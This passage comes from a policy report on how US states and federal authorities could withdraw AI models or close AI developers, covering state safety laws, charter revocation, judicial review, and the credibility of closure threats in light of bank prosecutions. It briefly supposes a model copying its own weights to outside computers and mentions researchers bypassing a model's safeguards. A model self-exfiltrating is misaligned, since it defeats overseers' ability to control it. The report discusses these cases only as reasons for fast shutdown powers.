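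New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

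A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. These laws may still help an authority stop a model under another power, because incident reports and audits would give it evidence. The Pentagon relied on a four-page memo when it excluded Anthropic.

Congress could weaken the state laws before they have much effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2026, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised bill had followed.

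### Could a state revoke an AI developer's charter?

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, which owns OpenAI's business, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group, is also a Delaware corporation. Delaware's Attorney General would therefore have to bring any case to revoke their charters, and the Court of Chancery would decide it.

California, where both companies have their headquarters, did not grant their charters, so it cannot revoke them. States other than Delaware can at most stop a Delaware company from doing local business. New York's Business Corporation Law, for example, lets the attorney general seek such a ban for conduct that would justify dissolving a New York company. An AI developer would argue that serving a model over the internet is interstate business, which a single state has limited power to prohibit.

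Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. In its first year, it reports two safety incidents three weeks late. In its second year, it learns that its model underrates chest pain in women and hides this from hospitals, and 14 patients die. It pleads guilty to lying to a regulator and pays a fine. In its fourth year, it hides another dangerous fault.

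The late reports would not be enough to revoke Larkfield's charter, even though they broke the law. The first cover-up seriously harmed the public and could well count as misuse of corporate powers. But a judge would probably ask whether new managers, an outside monitor and an order against the model would protect patients. The court that declined to dissolve Donald Trump's businesses had found fraud, but chose a monitor instead. By the second cover-up, Larkfield would have a record of serious, repeated violations, and a judge would have little reason to trust its promise to reform.

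Larkfield would still have a good defence if most of its business was lawful and hospitals relied on it. Its position would be much weaker if it had also defied court orders, because the judge could no longer assume that a milder order would work. The Delaware provision on companies that ignore a court's peremptory command might even oblige the Attorney General to act.

A developer's status as a public benefit corporation gives the state one more argument. Anthropic's stated purpose, for example, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company with a similar purpose that knowingly endangered the public would arguably be misusing its charter. No court appears to have tested this argument. Directors have wide discretion over how to pursue the public purpose, so the argument would work better against deliberate concealment than against a bad judgement about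 risk.

No attorney general appears to have sued to revoke a major AI developer's charter, or publicly threatened to. The nearest example is from January 2024, when the advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's non-profit parent had abandoned its charitable purpose, and to seek its dissolution if it had.

OpenAI needed to restructure without opposition from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who used that leverage to negotiate conditions, announced in October 2025. One condition let the non-profit's safety committee halt the release of a model. This gave the attorneys general a way to stop a model without threatening to close the company, although they left the decision to a committee of OpenAI's own directors. They would have less leverage over a developer that had no charitable assets and did not need their approval.

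### Should a court decide before the shutdown?

The House bill would let DHS act first and leave the developer to challenge the order afterwards, while Anthropic's proposal would require the attorney general to persuade a judge first.

Stopping a model before a court reviews the case makes most sense when a short delay could do permanent harm. If a model is helping attackers break into hospitals, or copying its weights to outside computers, a court can't undo the damage a week later. But a developer that still has the weights can restart a model after a mistaken shutdown.

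The US Supreme Court has accepted this reasoning for other dangers. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let city officials destroy food they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue for damages later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it let inspectors immediately close a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

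The House bill has the same five-day deadline, but DHS could meet it by doing nothing. Danger from a model is also harder to verify than danger from a mine, where an inspector can look at a crack in a dam. An official may have to rely on someone else's test of a model and guess what attackers could do with the result. Roll Call cites Anthropic's account that the June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor, and no court heard the evidence.

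A hearing before the government acts can catch simple mistakes. For example, the Pentagon mistakenly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, which Anthropic could have quickly corrected if asked.

Political misuse is a more serious danger. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports that President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government in the contract dispute. Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public statements, although the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim under a different law. The power to switch off a critic's product for everyone would be a much stronger weapon than the power to stop buying it. Requiring a judge's approval would not remove this danger, since the two courts disagreed about largely the same evidence, but it would make officials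 put their reasons on record before a shutdown order took effect.

Shutdown orders may also restrict speech, because people use models to write, research and argue. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If higher courts disagree, the House bill could be open to constitutional challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case, but the House bill leaves it to the developer to sue.

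Prior review can be quick. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side if the danger is urgent enough. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. A judge who has never seen the technology might trust the government at that stage, but the government would still have to justify the order at a proper hearing soon afterwards.

Whether a one-day delay is too long depends on how imminent the danger is. Suppose officials who want to shut down Larkfield's model are right 60% of the time, a judge would catch half of their mistakes, and a mistaken shutdown costs customers $180 million. Review before a shutdown then saves $36 million on average. Suppose also that if the danger is real, waiting a day for the judge carries a 1% chance of disaster. Shutting the model down before review is then better only if the disaster would cost more than $6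 billion. If the chance is 5%, the threshold falls to $1.2 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the chance that the judge wrongly refuses the order.

A law could combine the two approaches by letting an agency stop a model immediately, with the order expiring after a few days unless the government persuaded a court to extend it. The agency could then respond to a real emergency, and the developer would not have to negotiate under an order that might last indefinitely. The hardest part would be choosing the time limit. A judge needs several days to understand the evidence, but a hospital that depends on the model may have trouble within the first day, and the developer could permanently lose customers.

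## Would a threat to close a major AI developer be believed?

A major AI developer would have good reason to doubt a threat to close it. Closure would hurt so many customers that officials might well back down, much as American prosecutors did with the bank HSBC in 2012. A threat to make it withdraw a single model is easier to believe, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two in June 2026.

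### Why officials back down

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A government may think a penalty is right when it announces it but too damaging when it has to impose it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government wants nobody to live there, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, its best option is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams.

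The formal version has two periods. Social welfare depends on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂, and on people's decisions, x₁ and x₂. People choose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so officials choose the π₂ that is best from then on and ignore how the expectation of it affected x₁. The result is generally worse than if the government had made the best plan at the start and kept to it. This can happen even if the officials are competent and care about the future.

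For an AI developer, x₁ includes how much it spends on safety and how heavily its customers rely on it. If everyone expects the government to back down, the developer will spend less on safety and its customers won't test a substitute, which makes closure even more disruptive.

### Harm, disruption and error

Suppose an authority is deciding whether to close Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model drafts discharge letters for 400 hospitals. It will go ahead only if

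H > D + E

H is the harm the authority expects to prevent. D is the disruption to hospitals, patients and staff. E is the expected loss from a mistaken order, which is the chance that the authority is wrong about the danger multiplied by the value of what the order would destroy.

These numbers are all invented. The authority sees an 80% chance that the model will cause $750 million of harm, so H is $600 million. No hospital has a substitute, and each would lose $2.25 million while it found one, so D is $900 million. There is a 20% chance that the authority is wrong and would destroy a sound business worth $1 billion, so E is $200 million. Closure would therefore cost $1.1 billion to prevent $600 million of expected harm, and Larkfield can do the same calculation.

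Suppose the hospitals have already tested a second model, and the authority has a plan for moving them to it. D halves, but closure still costs slightly too much. The authority will act only if it can instead withdraw the model and put the weights in custody. If the withdrawal turns out to be a mistake, Larkfield gets its model back after losing $100 million, so E falls to $20 million. H also falls a little, because someone might put the stored weights back into service.

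| Situation (millions of dollars) | H | D | E | D + E | Does the authority act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, no substitute | 600 | 900 | 200 | 1,100 | No |
| Closure, with tested substitutes and a plan | 600 | 450 | 200 | 650 | No |
| Reversible withdrawal, with the same preparation | 570 | 450 | 20 | 470 | Yes |

Larkfield cannot see the authority's estimates, so it has to guess how likely the authority is to act. Suppose Larkfield could save $50 million by skipping safety work, with a 50% chance that an audit would catch it. If closure would cost it $1 billion, the threat of closure deters Larkfield if it sees at least a 10% chance that the authority would close it once caught. If permanently withdrawing the model would cost it $400 million, the threat of withdrawal deters it if it sees at least a 25% chance. Withdrawal is the milder penalty, but it may deter more because Larkfield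 has much better reason to expect it.

The model leaves out the effect on other developers. If closing Larkfield would frighten them into preventing another $100 million of harm, closure becomes worthwhile in the second row. An authority that expects to supervise the same companies for years should count this benefit, but an official who will leave before it appears may not.

### HSBC and "too big to jail"

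In December 2012 HSBC admitted breaking US money laundering and sanctions laws. At least $881 million in drug money had passed through its US bank, according to the Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and agreed to pay $665 million in civil penalties. It avoided a conviction by signing a five-year deferred prosecution agreement.

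Internal Treasury emails in the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) show how close the Justice Department came to seeking a guilty plea from HSBC in 2012. The department's money laundering section had recommended it. On a call on September 11, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, said that a plea would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter. Britain's financial regulator warned that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster". The British finance minister, George Osborne, had sent the Federal Reserve a similar warning on September 10. In November, Attorney General Eric Holder offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

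Republican staff wrote the report about a Democratic administration, and it carries a notice that the committee had not officially adopted it. The emails come from the Treasury, so they show the Justice Department's reasoning only second-hand. Still, Holder's own testimony supports the staff's reading. In March 2013 he told senators that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". But after an outcry, he told a House committee in May that banks were "not too big to jail".

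It is unclear whether anyone had estimated what prosecuting HSBC would do to the financial system. The Justice Department asked the Treasury, which replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. Prosecutors therefore relied heavily on warnings from HSBC's home government and regulator, which had an interest in protecting the bank. The warnings may have been correct, but prosecutors had little to check them against. An AI regulator without its own estimates would be just as poorly placed to check a developer's predictions that closing it would cause chaos.

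HSBC also bargained with some success. Holder had offered the agreement on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis and wanted it public by November 14, but the two sides were still exchanging drafts in December, and the final text was softer. Under the first version, executives who failed on compliance would lose the year's bonus, but under the final one senior executives only risked losing it.

### When conviction became survivable

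Prosecutors became more willing to seek convictions once they could do so without closing the company. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $2.6 billion and $8.9 billion, respectively. Breslow (2014), in *Could BNP Conviction Signal the End of “Too Big To Jail”?*, reports that Credit Suisse's shares rose on the day of its conviction. The law professor Brandon Garrett told Breslow that prosecutors were learning to settle with regulators first, so that a conviction would not destroy the bank. This fits Markoff's finding that convictions had not brought down public companies.

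Prosecutors considered charging JPMorgan Chase over its dealings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reportedly would not assure them that the bank would keep its charter if convicted. They signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the bank in January 2014. The threat of conviction was therefore most believable when conviction did not threaten to close the company.

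*The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) found only four bank convictions between 2001 and 2012. Fines on the public companies that prosecutors pursued in those years averaged 0.04% of the companies' market value. The number of banks settling criminal cases jumped to 80 in 2015, but most were Swiss banks in a one-off tax programme.

Enforcement also changes with the administration. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) compares the last 20 months of the Obama administration with the first 20 of Trump's first term. Corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion, and the number of public companies prosecuted fell from 34 to 13. A few very large cases can shift such totals, but Garrett also documents a series of more lenient policies. A company that expects a friendlier administration has a reason to drag out its case.

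### Did living wills change investors' minds?

Nobody can directly observe whether a bank believes a threat, but its investors' beliefs affect prices. Investors who expect the government to rescue a bank will accept a lower return. If living wills make a rescue less likely, large banks should have to pay more for funding.

Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, tested this by comparing each bank that had to write a living will with a mix of banks that did not, weighted to match its earlier funding costs and characteristics such as size. Living wills raised annual funding costs by 0.22 percentage points, or about a tenth. The rise was larger at banks whose failure would have been more dangerous. The cost of deposits barely moved, presumably because insurance already protects most depositors. However, the comparison banks were typically much smaller, and other new rules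 also fell mainly on the largest banks in those years.

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses the market prices of large American banks' debt, shares and options to estimate how likely investors thought a government rescue was. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarises the results for six banks. Before the 2008 crisis, prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank fail. That chance rose to around 10% afterwards and at times reached 20%. On average, investors still put the chance of a rescue at roughly 87%.

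Years of reform, including living wills, therefore shifted expectations but did not reverse them. Even a small shift can matter, since Larkfield needed to see only a 10% chance of closure. But these studies concern banks that run out of money. Officials might be more willing to close a company that had endangered people, or less willing to close one that was still profitable.

### How replaceable are the leading AI developers?

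As much is already at stake at major AI developers as at the biggest banks. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. A $700 million fine would be 0.04% of that. DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying.

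Market value gives some indication of the political pressure officials would face, but it is a poor measure of disruption, because shareholders chose to take a risk and some of the lost business would go to rivals. Closure could also hurt lenders. Schiff (2026), a US senator, warns in *No AI company is too big to fail* that opaque debt is financing much of the AI industry's expansion, and wants Congress to rule out a bailout now. Schiff is worried about a crash, but the same debts would also concern an official considering closure for safety reasons.

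Competition makes a threat of closure more believable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of broadly similar ability, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals can switch in minutes. Even the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, while fighting a war. It could not have done so in a week, though, so a developer that supplies the military can be replaced but is hard to close suddenly.

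Rivals would also need enough computing power to serve the closed company's users. If ChatGPT closed tomorrow, hundreds of millions of people would all try to switch to the same two or three services. OpenAI's chips would become available, but its rivals would need contracts and time before they could use them.

Shared suppliers add to the risk. A hospital that buys models from two developers through the same cloud company still depends on that one company. If a large developer closed and stopped paying for its data centres, the lost income could hurt the cloud company that also serves its rivals.

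Businesses that have built their workflows around one model would find it hardest to switch. If the government withdrew that model, they could move to a newer one from the same developer, as most customers in Kim's study did. But closing the developer would remove all its models at once, so D is likely to be much higher than for withdrawing one model.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators usually have penalties short of closure. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator uses persuasion. Above that come warnings, fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when it starts cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the threat of revocation makes persuasion more effective,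 and that a regulator with only a drastic penalty will seldom use it.

For Larkfield, the steps might look like this:

| What the authority does | What would move it to the next step |
|---|---|
| Tells Larkfield to fix a fault by a set date | Larkfield misses the date without a good reason |
| Publishes a warning and appoints an outside monitor | The monitor finds that Larkfield is hiding test results |
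| Imposes a fine larger than what Larkfield saved | Larkfield pays and repeats the offence |
| Bans the dangerous use and stops Larkfield taking new customers | Larkfield gets round the ban |
| Withdraws the model and puts the weights in custody | Larkfield secretly runs a copy |
| Asks a court to close the company | |

Each step makes closure easier. The published warning prompts hospitals to test another supplier, and the ban on new customers stops D from growing. The monitor's findings reduce the chance of error. By the last step, Larkfield's defiance is also good evidence that milder penalties do not work, which raises the harm that only closure can prevent.

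A warning may do more harm than intended, however, because Larkfield's customers could leave after the second step, much as Arthur Andersen's did before the verdict. The authority should therefore have the evidence reviewed before it publishes anything. The pyramid suits repeated offences that cause survivable harm, but if a model is helping someone attack hospitals today, the authority has to start with withdrawal.

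A threat of closure is hard to believe when a regulator does not escalate its penalties for repeat offences, as prosecutors' treatment of UBS shows. *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* lists a deferred prosecution agreement with the bank in 2009, non-prosecution agreements in 2011 and 2012, and a guilty plea by a subsidiary in 2013. In 2015 UBS agreed to plead guilty, and prosecutors said it had breached the 2012 agreement. It paid $203 million for the breach, far less than other banks agreed to pay in that year's currency-rigging cases. After this, UBS had little reason to fear that a further offence would put it out of business.

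### If nobody would ever use it

A threat to close one of the largest AI developers would probably be a bluff today, even as the last step in a pyramid of escalating penalties. Closing Google over its AI models would also take search and email away from billions of people, and no official would seriously consider it. A court could instead order Google to stop offering a model.

If an authority has never closed a major developer that sells little besides AI, that is weak evidence about whether it would, because a threat that deterred perfectly would never have to be carried out. The authority's preparations are better evidence. A developer should take the threat more seriously if the authority keeps a current list of its customers, has tested substitutes with them, and has already closed a smaller developer without much trouble.

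Congress could try to remove officials' choice by making closure automatic after, say, a third serious offence. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules over discretion for this reason. But officials can get around a rule if they think applying it would be too harmful. Prosecutors convicted a shell company to keep Pfizer in the federal health programmes, and President Trump declined to enforce the TikTok deadline. Officials are more likely to enforce a strict rule if the government has first lowered D and E.

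### Political misuse

Preparing substitutes and storing weights also makes it easier to issue an unjustified closure order. A president who wanted to punish a critical developer would face fewer complaints from hospitals if they could all switch in a day. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry.

The law could make unjustified orders harder to issue without obstructing justified ones by requiring the authority to publish its technical findings, apply the same test to every developer and get a judge's approval for the top two steps, with a short exception for emergencies. These rules would make it harder to disguise a political grudge as a safety concern, though a determined government might still manage it.

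Making enforcers more independent would also help prevent excessive leniency. Garrett proposes permanent corporate enforcement units with their own staff and budgets, modelled partly on the Justice Department's antitrust division. He accepts that policy changes would still affect them. But a developer would gain less by waiting for an election if the same specialists were likely to handle its case afterwards.

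### Moving abroad or to open weights

Closure prevents less harm if the dangerous activity moves to other models. In the last row of Larkfield's table, withdrawal prevents $570 million of harm and costs $470 million. If more than about 17.5% of that harm would happen anyway, withdrawal costs more than the harm it prevents.

How much would move depends on the danger. If Larkfield's model gives bad medical advice because of a fault in its training, hospitals that switch to a foreign model may be safer. If criminals are using the model to find software flaws, they will look for another model that can do the same. Anthropic made roughly this argument in June, when it said that other public models had the capability that worried the government.

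Reincorporating abroad would help a developer less than moving to New Jersey helped the sugar trust. The European Union's powers apply to any developer that sells models there, wherever its headquarters are. The United States could also penalise the app stores and cloud companies that carry a foreign model, as it threatened to do with TikTok. But the developer would keep its foreign customers, and the country it left would lose the developer's staff and taxes, along with much of its own ability to inspect the work.

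Open-weight models are harder to deal with because users can run them privately. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, so withdrawing a closed model may delay a dangerous use without preventing it. A delay can still be valuable if it gives software companies time to fix the flaws that attackers would have found.

The threat could also make matters worse by leading the developer to release the model's weights, since the authority would gain little by withdrawing a model that anyone could download. Before announcing that it was considering withdrawal, the authority would need a court order barring the developer from releasing or transferring the weights.
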